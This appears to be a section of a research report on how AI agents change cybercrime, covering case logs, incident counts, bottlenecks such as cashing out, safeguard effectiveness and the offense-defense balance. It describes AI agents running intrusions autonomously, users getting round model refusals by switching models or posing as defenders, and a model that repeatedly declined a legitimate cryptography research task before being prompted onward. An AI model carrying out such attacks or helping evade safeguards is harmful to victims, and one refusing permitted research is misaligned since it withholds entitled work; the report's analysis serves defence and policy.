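Someone with little understanding of programming got an AI model to write software for denial-of-service attacks. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions but needed constant help from the model when things went wrong. Another user, whom Talos judged to be a junior or intermediate security tester, had AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website but did not get in. Some of that person's work may have been legitimate.

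The most capable operators had AI run attacks from start to finish without supervision. A set of AI agents called Hephaestus broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, over several months. Talos refers to the operators of Hephaestus in the plural, so this case doesn't show what one person can do.

Many of the other cases involved people who understood a criminal business better than they understood software. One operator had a list of 9,180 computers to attack and collected data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Talos considered this person fairly good at running intrusions but a weak programmer.

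A bulk-mail sender similarly knew the email business well but left almost all of the programming to AI. The system worked badly, and an authentication fault lasted for the whole recorded period, so Gmail started limiting the messages. But the sender knew enough to doubt a report that all 2,050 messages in a batch had arrived.

These cases complicate the finding that AI helps people who are already skilled. The people who gained on the forums were mostly programmers, while some of the biggest gains in the logs went to people who couldn't program well but knew what a working operation should look like. Both groups could tell when the AI had made a mistake, which complete beginners often can't.

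In each case, Talos judged skill and results from much the same material. An attacker may look skilled because their project worked, so some of the link between skill and success may come from this way of judging them. Talos also doesn't give the number of logs or people it studied, so its examples show what can happen but not how often.

Criminals who rent ransomware from others use AI too. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers connected to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held the 8,257 messages, stolen passwords and 46 versions of file-locking software. The affiliates evidently found AI useful enough to keep using it, but the number of messages doesn't show whether it helped them collect more ransoms.

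### How often AI carried out the attack

Daniel Miessler, the security writer who counted the free attack programs, also runs *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks in which the attacker used, or probably used, AI. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 incidents since the start of 2023.

The site grades each case by the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. It lists 146 cases as confirmed, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator reported AI use and had evidence for it. Another 110 are rated "strong", usually because a security company inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33, including the attack on the Kaikatsu Club internet cafés, are only suspected. The grades don't measure harm, so a confirmed case can still be a failed attack.

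| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | None | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | None | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Part of the rise in the total is probably due to greater interest, since security companies now look for AI and get attention when they find it. Greater interest is a less convincing explanation for the last column, because an attack carried out by AI would have been bigger news in 2024 than in 2026, and somebody would probably have reported it then. The move from advice to action therefore looks real, even if its exact size is uncertain. In 25 of the 92 cases, the AI ran the attack on its own.

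Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases. Most of the others have a single source, often an organisation that sells AI or security products. Miessler acknowledges that the site omits some attacks and is wrong about others.

The totals are also a poor measure of leverage. The list includes spies, fraud gangs and people who faked a relative's voice, and its main counts don't separate individuals from groups. A scam with one victim counts as much as a breach that affects millions of people.

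### Why the sources disagree

Each source selects different people and measures something different about them.

| Source | Who gets in | Who is missing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Users whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail | Users it missed, and those who used only other companies' models | How worrying their use of AI was |
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | Private groups and people who keep quiet | What they say about AI |
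| Talos | People who left logs where researchers could find them | More careful attackers | What they built and did |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Attacks that somebody noticed and published | Unnoticed attacks and most failures | How many reports there are |

These findings can all be accurate and still give opposite impressions of who benefits. In an invented example, 900 beginners and 100 skilled hackers use AI to attack companies. If 1% of the beginners and 20% of the skilled hackers succeed, the successful attackers are 9 beginners and 20 skilled hackers.

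A forum reader would mostly see the 891 beginners who failed, and might conclude that AI is useless to beginners. Someone counting published break-ins would find beginners behind 9 of the 29, almost a third, and might conclude that anyone can now hack a company. An AI company would see 1,000 people making similar requests, and might conclude that skill hardly matters.

The 1% success rate is the more useful figure for ordinary crime, because it shows that most beginners would be wasting their time, but the nine successes matter more for systemic targets, where a single one might be enough. The beginner whose agents breached 14 companies shows that such exceptions exist, though nobody knows how many similar people tried and failed.

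Unlike the RAND trial, these sources have no comparison groups, so they are better evidence about who uses AI and what happens next than about uplift.

### Cases after the forum study

The sources also cover different periods, which matters because agents improved so quickly. The main forum sample ended on 10 December 2025, so it missed most of the attack on Mexican government agencies, which continued into January. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) puts the theft at 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data.

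The update ended on 10 July 2026, so it could have included discussion of the Mexican case. It ended too early to cover the September card thefts from 25 companies, the October website campaign or the fully automated attack that Google announced in November. It also predates Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November, which describes one operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

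Hughes and colleagues saw almost no sign on the forums that criminals were using agents for hacking, but that finding now looks out of date because several attackers clearly were within months. These later cases do less to undermine the finding about beginners, because the attackers' skills are mostly unknown and the October hacker seems to have been experienced.

Paganini (2026) found in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* that AI helped attackers work on a larger scale, but that they still depended on their targets' old systems and poor protection.

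A Chinese hacker let agents running on DeepSeek attack some targets autonomously and attacked others manually with conventional methods. Only the manual attacks succeeded, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The targets may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the hacker was better than the agents.

UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), published four days later, describes what may be the same campaign. After a single instruction from a person, an agent chose its own targets, looked for weaknesses and launched attacks. The attacks failed because the targets' owners had set up their software properly.

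## The bottlenecks that remain

The parts of a crime that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole crime can go. Suppose an extortion takes one person 100 hours, and AI makes 60 of those hours of work ten times faster. The job then takes 46 hours, 6 for the faster work and 40 for the rest, which is about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if the AI worked instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so the maximum speedup is 2.5 times.

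Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes,

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

The law applies to cases like the July 2026 attack, in which one person compromised a company's cloud system in 72 hours. If the intrusion went seven times faster than usual but was normally half the work of the extortion, the whole crime would have gone 1.75 times faster.

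### How the limit can rise

The limit on leverage depends on how much work is left for the person. It is 2.5 times when AI does 60% of the work, 5 times at 80%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Progress can therefore seem slow while AI takes over the first half of a job, then become very fast as the last manual steps disappear.

An attacker can also raise the limit by spreading the manual work over many targets. Suppose the 40 hours go on planning and tools that serve ten attacks. Without AI, the ten attacks take 40 + 10 × 60 = 640 hours. With ten agents working in parallel, they take 46 hours, almost 14 times faster. But if each victim needs 40 hours of the attacker's own time, even unlimited agents let the attacker reach only 2.5 times as many victims.

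The formula also assumes that the person could have done the whole job without AI. A beginner who could never have written the software has no unaided completion time to compare with, and the gain is in what AI enables them to do.

Anthropic's records suggest that, until early 2026, most criminals used AI for only part of an attack. Gaining extra privileges, moving through the network, taking data out and doing damage, which all come late in an attack, made up 8.7% of recorded actions on the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. The website campaign of October 2026 and the automated attack that Google announced in November suggest that this share has since grown, at least for some attackers.

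### Turning access into money

A thief who has someone's banking password still has to move the money somewhere the bank can't recover it. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that this step was the real limit on online bank fraud.

Their argument starts from an American rule that banks must refund customers for fraudulent electronic transfers, apart from the first $50, if the customer reports the loss promptly. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could send their savings to their own secret account, claim that a thief had done it, and collect a refund, and banks would go broke. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password, and they usually ask people to appear in person or confirm by phone before sending money irreversibly.

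Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it for a commission. Many mules think they have found a job working from home. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, give the example of a thief who sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the $8,100 sent to the thief comes out of the mule's own money.

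Mules are much scarcer than stolen passwords. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every account a mule was available to empty. The security journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and were worth a little under $10,000 each to the gang.

A thief with enough mules for ten such transfers can collect $81,000, whether they have 1,000 stolen passwords or 100,000. An AI agent that stole passwords a hundred times faster would not increase that amount.

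Criminals' choices fit this explanation. In 2007 the four largest American financial firms by assets managed more than $4 trillion between them but attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks, which trick people into giving up their passwords. PayPal handled far less money but was targeted by 40% of phishing sites. Fidelity, one of the four, didn't have stronger logins than PayPal. But PayPal existed to let strangers send each other money, while Fidelity mostly held people's savings.

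Banks also recovered much of what thieves managed to send. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small businesses and other organisations, reported by Krebs, that came to about $5 million, of which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. These cases aren't a fair sample, because a journalist chose which ones to write about, but they show that a large transfer could still fail after a successful break-in.

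This research is old, and its conclusions cover only the bank accounts of American consumers. Since then, cryptocurrency has given criminals a way to collect money without mules. Ransomware victims send the payment themselves, and no bank can reverse it. This weakened the bottleneck years before AI agents appeared, and it helps explain why so many attackers in recent cases chose extortion.

Cryptocurrency doesn't remove the problem entirely. Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins after the 2021 attack, and the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of them within about a month. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check customers' identities, and anyone can follow bitcoin payments on a public record.

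Criminals who sell things also need a bank that will process card payments. Around 2010, researchers placed 120 orders for medicines, software and fake watches advertised in spam emails. Only 13 banks handled the payments they could trace, and three of those banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they had collected. Web addresses cost under a dollar and hosting was easy to find, but getting a new merchant account took at least five days and often much longer. Over the next four months, the sellers moved between banks, but only one new bank appeared.

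Cashing out is probably the bottleneck that AI has weakened least. A chatbot can write the spam and build the shop, but it can't make a bank accept the shop as a customer. It could plausibly help recruit money mules, since that takes believable job offers and a lot of patient messaging, but banks would still look for accounts that receive money and quickly send it abroad.

### Knowing what to ask and what went wrong

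A person still has to choose a goal, notice when an agent is failing and decide what to do about it. The state-linked group that Anthropic caught in 2025 left most of its tactical hacking to Claude, but according to Guru and colleagues a person set the strategy and directed the final download of stolen data. The group was well resourced, but it apparently still wanted people to make the important decisions.

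A researcher's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows how small but important this contribution can be. The researcher asked it to improve on the best known attack on AES, a standard encryption method. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the model several times failed to engage with the problem or said it was impossible, and the researcher kept it going with a few short prompts. It then worked almost entirely alone. Writing those prompts must have taken minutes, but a beginner would probably have accepted the model's answers and given up.

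Judgement matters less for breaking in than it did a year ago, since the October hacker's tactical instructions were fewer than 100 characters long. It still matters when a mistake is easy to miss. Whoever directed the JadePuffer ransomware attack apparently didn't notice that the agent had never saved the decryption key.

The need for a knowledgeable person is shrinking quickly as agents get better at checking their own work. It is shrinking more slowly for work that an agent can't easily test. For example, an agent that can confirm it has got into a server still can't tell whether a frightened company director is about to pay or call the police.

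### Computing power

Most of the attacks in this report needed very little computing, but some of the most damaging attacks imaginable would need a great deal. RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data, relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. A software company's key would be a systemic target because anyone who could find those primes could forge the company's signature, and other people's computers might then accept a harmful update as genuine.

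AI has recently helped researchers factor larger numbers than before. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days.

Weis works at Anthropic and ran the calculation on idle GPUs, the processors that also run AI models. By one estimate, a factorisation of this kind would take a single GPU 4,900 days and cost about $400,000 at market prices. That is 40 times the budget that RAND's scale allows a professional working alone. If the cost halved every two years, it would stay above that budget for more than ten years.

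The cost could fall faster because AI also helps find better methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers cut the cost of forging signatures made with these older keys and found a cheaper way to factor them. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a different attack, on a simplified form called textbook RSA, is within reach of states but not yet very practical.

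Finding the methods is expensive too. The Mythos result on AES took about a week and $100,000 of model usage. But once someone publishes a better method, others can use it without repeating the research.

Computing power is becoming less of a bottleneck for attacks on 1024-bit keys, which survive mainly in old equipment, though an individual would still struggle to pay for one. It remains a major bottleneck for attacks on keys of 2048 bits or more, which Kovacs describes as secure and which most websites now use. It hardly limits ordinary break-ins, which cost about $50 each, so 8,000 of them would cost as much as that one factorisation.

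### Getting the strongest models

Companies can delay misuse by restricting who can buy their most capable models. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, an individual with $10,000 had no legitimate way to buy access. The organisations with access could look for flaws in their own software first.

The best open-weight models are only about five months behind the best commercial ones. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February, this lag means they can handle hacking tasks about half the length of those the best commercial models can handle.

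Half is still a lot, because a lone attacker who wants to break into badly protected websites doesn't need the best model and may have had a good enough one for some time. The lag protects well-defended targets more, since an attack that only the strongest models can carry out stays out of reach for a few months. Defenders benefit only if they use those months to fix something, and many small suppliers won't.

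A person who downloads a model may still depend on other companies. The largest models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so most individuals would have to rent computers to run them. The rental company may not see what the model is doing, but it has a payment record.

### How well safeguards work

Companies' models refuse many dangerous requests, as many participants in RAND's trial discovered, and this is the best evidence that safeguards slow people down. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra complied with about a fifth as many prohibited hacking requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing its own product, so a determined outsider might get past the safeguards more often. Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging evidence on crime forums that safeguards were helping to stop new kinds of harm from growing.

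A company's refusal rate can be accurate and still overstate the share of attacks its safeguards prevent, because someone who gets a refusal may do that step without AI or switch to another model instead of giving up. The hacker who attacked Mexican government bodies reportedly turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems.

Safeguards have also failed. They didn't stop a beginner from breaching 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic banned the 2025 extortionist only after the campaign had reached at least 17 organisations. Each of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study left a detailed record of malicious activity before it was banned. These cases can't show how often safeguards fail, because people who gave up after a refusal don't appear in reports of attacks.

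Stricter safeguards can also hinder the people who defend networks, because they often need the same help as attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers and 9,900 honest security workers use a model. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest workers would block 90 attackers and 495 honest workers. If the blocked workers then switched to weaker tools, their employers' networks might become less safe.

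Anthropic has tried to deal with this by separating clearly prohibited requests from ambiguous ones. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues described filters on its most capable models that block prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, as soon as someone asks for it. Requests that either attackers or defenders might make go through a verification programme for defenders. This should let the company restrict unverified users without shutting out security professionals, although it also gives criminals a reason to pose as them.

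Safeguards on hosted models seem to be getting stronger, while good models without effective safeguards are getting easier to find. The stronger safeguards mostly affect people who want the very best model or don't know how to use anything else, a group that still includes many beginners.

### Getting caught

Criminals who work together can betray each other. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, managers, street criminals and their protectors, many of whom work in groups organised much like firms. DarkSide and REvil, two highly professional groups of this kind, were behind the Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya attacks respectively.

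Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance in a given year of informing or of getting arrested and talking. The chance that at least one does is then about 40% for someone with ten accomplices, compared with 5% for someone with one. Replacing people with AI agents removes most of this danger, but also some protection, since a lone attacker has no accomplice with friends in the local police.

Using a hosted AI model adds a risk of detection for a bad actor, because the company that runs it can see what the user types. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 84% had used AI for techniques meant to avoid detection by their victims, and the AI company had a record of those requests. The developer of a downloaded model has no such record, so it can't ban or report the user.

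Attackers who use downloaded models can still give themselves away. Cairn's users left their control panels open to the internet, and some of the people Cisco's researchers studied left complete logs of their work. Agents create a lot of records, and a careless user may not know where those records are.

Attacking more targets also creates more chances to make a mistake. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing who was behind it, someone who tried 1,200 websites would have about a 70% chance of exposure. The true figure would be lower because the attempts aren't really independent, since a person who hides well from one victim probably hides well from the next. But an attacker who uses agents to attack many targets still runs a greater risk of exposure than one who picks a few.

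An attacker who is identified may never be arrested. Florêncio and Herley describe prosecution for stealing passwords as extremely rare, and an attacker in a country that won't extradite them may not care about being identified. Detection also comes too late to prevent harm that takes a few hours. This bottleneck is probably weakening for individuals who avoid accomplices and hosted models.

### Why better tools may not mean more crime

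Lower costs should attract more criminals, but their total takings may not rise. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, compare people who build cybercrime businesses with the founders of technology start-ups. They divide the growth of a new kind of crime into six parts, which Hughes and colleagues apply to AI:

1. Something has to make the crime possible, such as a new payment system.
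2. Newcomers must overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill.
3. Somebody has to find a way to grow beyond the first experiments.
4. Bottlenecks can stop that growth.
5. Defenders have to be absent or ineffective.
6. Eventually the crime reaches saturation, when criminals compete for the same victims or resources.

AI most obviously lowers the barriers to entry, and agents give criminals a way to expand their operations. Neither helps much if something else is limiting the crime. For years, fraud with stolen passwords was easy to get into and the passwords were plentiful, but a shortage of money mules still held it back.

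Saturation can even make total takings fall as the number of criminals rises. Suppose 1,000 thieves share $10 million a year from one kind of fraud, or $10,000 each. If better tools bring in another 4,000 thieves, and banks respond with tighter checks that cut the total to $8 million, each thief makes $1,600. Florêncio and Herley made this argument about password theft, where nothing kept newcomers out and more theft led to better defences.

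Criminals also have trouble paying for growth. Anderson and colleagues wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, that a gang has to fund new products from its own profits because it can't raise money from investors. They compared this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". AI helps with this problem because a criminal who can rent an agent for a few dollars doesn't need to save up for a programmer's wages.

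AI agents may also help with dull work. *Crime is boring* argues that cybercrime has become an industry in which poorly paid contractors do tedious maintenance, and agents could do this work without getting bored or resigning. Hughes and colleagues consider the difficulty of automating administration, customer management and cashing out a key barrier to growth for many of these businesses, so progress there could matter more than better hacking.

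The six-part account is convincing about crime as a business but much less useful for predicting rare disasters. In the invented example, takings fell by a fifth while the number of thieves grew fivefold. If each thief had the same small chance of accidentally disabling an important supplier, the risk of such an accident would also have grown fivefold.

### People who only want to do damage

The same AI tool can speed up sabotage much more than extortion, because an attacker who doesn't want money has no need to negotiate, persuade a victim that paying will help, or cash out. In the 100-hour extortion, suppose that 30 of the 40 manual hours went on the ransom and the payment. An attacker who only wants to destroy data then has a 70-hour job, and AI can do 60 hours of it. If AI does those 60 hours of work ten times faster, the whole job takes 16 hours, a speedup of about 4.4 times. However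 fast the AI gets, the speedup can't exceed 7 times for sabotage, compared with 2.5 times for extortion.

| | Someone who wants money | Someone who wants to do systemic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Anyone who can pay | Something that many others rely on |
| Victim's recovery | Can help, because victims pay to get their data back | Limits the damage |
| Staying hidden | Until the money is safe | Until the damage is done |
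| Paying for more attempts | From earlier proceeds | From savings |

Sabotage is also harder than extortion. An extortionist can make a living by attacking dental practices, but someone who wants to disrupt a country's card payments has very few suitable targets, and those are more likely to have guards, backups and staff who can restore the service. None of the publicly reported AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seems to have caused a long shutdown, although most of the attackers may not have wanted one.

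Professional criminals also have business reasons to avoid systemic damage. After the Colonial Pipeline attack left American drivers queuing for fuel, DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society. Within a week of the pipeline's shutdown, the group said it was closing under pressure from the authorities. An attacker with a grudge, however, might consider the same disruption a success.

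That person would probably have a fixed budget. At the October campaign's price of about $4 an attempt, savings of $5,000 would pay for roughly 1,200 attempts on ordinary websites. A saboteur would then be out of money, because sabotage brings in no proceeds, whereas a thief could use what they stole to pay for 1,200 more.

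## The argument that wide access multiplies dangerous people

A saboteur with $5,000 and a grudge would probably fail to shut down anything important. But if enough people have AI agents, even a very unlikely attacker may exist somewhere among them. The argument from numbers has four premises:

1. Very many people can get capable AI tools.
2. A small share of them want to cause mass harm.
3. Until now, a lack of skill or organisation has stopped most of those people.
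4. AI supplies what they lack.

If all four are true, the number of people who are both willing and able grows even if nobody becomes more malicious.

### Where the argument comes from

The worry predates chatbots. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would differ from nuclear weapons because misusing them would take knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

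The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Many cities would be destroyed, because in any large population a few people would use such a bomb out of hatred, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

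The more destructive a technology is, the fewer dangerous people it takes to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough.

Hacking is much closer to the first case. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. A day without card payments is nowhere near that, so the argument applies to systemic targets only if it also works for smaller disasters. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball.

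### The arithmetic

The argument comes down to a multiplication:

*expected number of dangerous people = users × share with intent × share of those able to reach a systemic target*

Suppose a billion people use AI and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wants to cause mass harm. If one in 1,000 of these people can reach a systemic target, the expected number who can is one. If AI raises that share to one in 100, the expected number is ten. Assuming the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them can reach a systemic target rises from 63% to almost 100%.

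All of these numbers are invented, and the answer changes enormously with the two shares.

| Share with intent | People with intent | If 1 in 10,000 are able | If 1 in 1,000 are able | If 1 in 100 are able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest, and nobody has measured either share well enough to choose between the figures. A survey can't find an intention that only one person in a million has. A survey of 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and joke answers would far outnumber genuine ones. Trials of novices are also too small to detect rare successes.

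The number of users is also less certain than it looks. A billion users would include people who only ask a chatbot for recipes. Far fewer people run agents, and those who want to misuse a company's best models have to get past its safeguards.

The frequency of past attacks gives some information about the product of the two shares. Suppose nobody acting alone had deliberately shut down a national payment system in the past 20 years. The true rate would then probably be below 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years, because a higher rate would produce 20 years without one less than 5% of the time. If the rate were just under that limit and AI multiplied it by ten, there would be an attack about every eight months. But the same record would also be consistent with a rate so low that multiplying it by ten would hardly matter.

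### Whether the willing lack only skill

Multiplying the two shares doesn't show how much AI adds, because that depends on how many willing people already have the skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks few do. He suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. He worries that AI will break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner an expert's abilities.

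It is also plausible that the most determined attackers tend to be technically skilled. Planning a large attack takes patience and attention to detail, and people with those qualities may well have learned a technical skill. In that case, they would need AI least.

How much an AI tool multiplies the number of dangerous people depends heavily on how skill and intent are related. Suppose that 1,000 users are willing to cause mass harm, and that one user in 1,000 has the necessary skill without AI. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of willing users with the skill is one. If skilled people are a tenth as likely to want mass harm, it is 0.1. If willing people tend to be unusually capable, it might be 100. An AI tool that gave the skill to all 1,000 would multiply the number of dangerous people by 1,000 in the first case, 10,000 in the second and ten in the third. However,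 the third case implies that 100 people could already have carried out such an attack, which is hard to believe unless something other than skill was stopping them.

Amodei names exceptions to his rule. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biological defence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. These cases show that some people have both skill and malice, but not how common such people are, since unskilled people with the same intentions rarely become famous. Aum was also an organisation, so its members had help that an individual lacks.

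Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who have an ability won't necessarily use it. Violent loners are often erratic, and most lack the patience for a biological attack, which might take months of work even with AI guidance. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change and ideological terrorists often plan for a long time.

His objection is weaker for hacking, because the user needs less patience when an agent does the work. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to get through AISI's hardest practice network, and much of that time didn't require the user's attention. Someone who would never spend three months learning to hack might still type an instruction to see what happens.

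### What the willing want

The second premise concerns people who want mass harm, but most offenders want money or status. A rise in AI-assisted fraud is therefore poor evidence that more people are about to attack the power supply.

But the premise leaves out people who do systemic harm by accident, as Robert Morris did with his worm in 1988. Suppose that ten million people use agents for petty attacks and each has a one in a million chance of disabling something important by mistake. The expected number of accidents is ten, the same as the number of deliberate attackers in the original example. Carelessness is much more common than malice and could do as much systemic harm.

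### How rare events can dominate

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the sceptical case in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his reply to Amodei. He argues that people mostly don't do things, and that those who seriously attempt mass harm are rare and bad at it. Otherwise, he says, the world would already look very different.

He doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the damage from such incidents follows a power law. In a power law, events get rarer as they get bigger, but slowly enough that a few huge ones can account for much of the total damage. In that case, the average damage can't be estimated well from a record of small failures.

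Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 petty attacks a year do $50,000 of damage each, or $50 million in total. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage from that rare attack is $200 million a year, four times the total from the petty ones. Yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would include no such attack.

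Mowshowitz had pandemics in mind, and it isn't clear that the worst cyberattacks would be as extreme. A disease spreads by itself and deaths can't be reversed, whereas staff can restore most computer systems within days or weeks. That limits the damage from one attack, although the limit may be high for a payment network. Amodei also thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks.

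A long tail doesn't prove that AI makes the worst events more likely, either. In the example, AI might make petty attacks ten times as common and leave the chance of the $20 billion attack at 1%. Expected damage would then rise from $250 million to $700 million a year, entirely because of the petty attacks. The argument from numbers requires AI to help people reach the rare targets as well as the easy ones.

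### Whether defenders gain as much

The four premises leave out what everyone else does with AI. A company can use the same models to find flaws in its own code, which an attacker often can't see. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking how AI will shift the advantage is more useful than asking which side has it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a shift of this kind. Their model covers zero days, which are flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, an attacker finds *A* of them, and defenders find and repair *D*. If the two sides search independently, the average number the attacker can use is

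*usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N*

Say that a program has 100 flaws and the defenders always find four times as many as a lone attacker. Better tools then help both sides in proportion:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defenders find | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 6 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the defenders have missed most of what the attacker finds. Later, the defenders have repaired nearly everything the attacker could find. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in other conflicts where defenders can eventually cover every point of attack.

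The basic model leaves out new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore conclude that automation would decisively favour defence only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. They also note that defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap seems likely when both sides use the same few AI models, though it would help less against an attacker with an unusual method.

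The evidence on finding flaws is encouraging for defenders. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but models have improved a lot since. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that a senior British official said in June 2026 that the government was using AI to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. The jump in recorded serious flaws that Epoch AI found in April and May fits this account.

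Repairing flaws is harder to speed up, because someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and that the repair doesn't break anything. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a model can write a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, which an expert may spend hours or days checking. Attackers can also hide new flaws in proposed repairs. The paper cites research that puts the cost of doing this at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against it, and reports that automatic checks catch only around 62% of attempts.

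Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders are rare. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes one in which agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running, the two sides' success rates did not differ significantly. The paper takes this as a sign of near parity. The result is evidence against a large advantage for attackers, but a small contest can miss a real difference.

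Defenders would have to repair every good flaw to be completely safe, because an attacker needs only one. The attacker's advantage is smaller if someone is watching the network, since a missed flaw does less harm when the intruder is removed within ten minutes. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends using AI to detect and respond to intruders as well as to remove flaws.

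### Why slow organisations may gain least

A security patch protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the usual reasoning about attack and defence does not hold for "trailing-edge organizations", which spend very little on security. These often include small providers of critical infrastructure.

AI that helps software makers repair flaws could leave these organisations worse off for a while. Suppose a program's makers repair two flaws a month and a town council installs updates three months late. At any time, the council's software has six publicly known flaws that the council hasn't patched. If AI lets the makers repair six a month, that number rises to 18. A bank that installs updates within a day would have 0.2 on average. Attackers can also study each update to find the flaw it repairs, as in the automated attack that Google described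 in November 2026.

The council would be safer once the makers ran out of old flaws to repair, but it might be using a program whose makers have gone out of business. Britain's cybersecurity agency expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across national infrastructure by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't cover known flaws, so slow organisations would still be exposed even if defenders won the race it describes.

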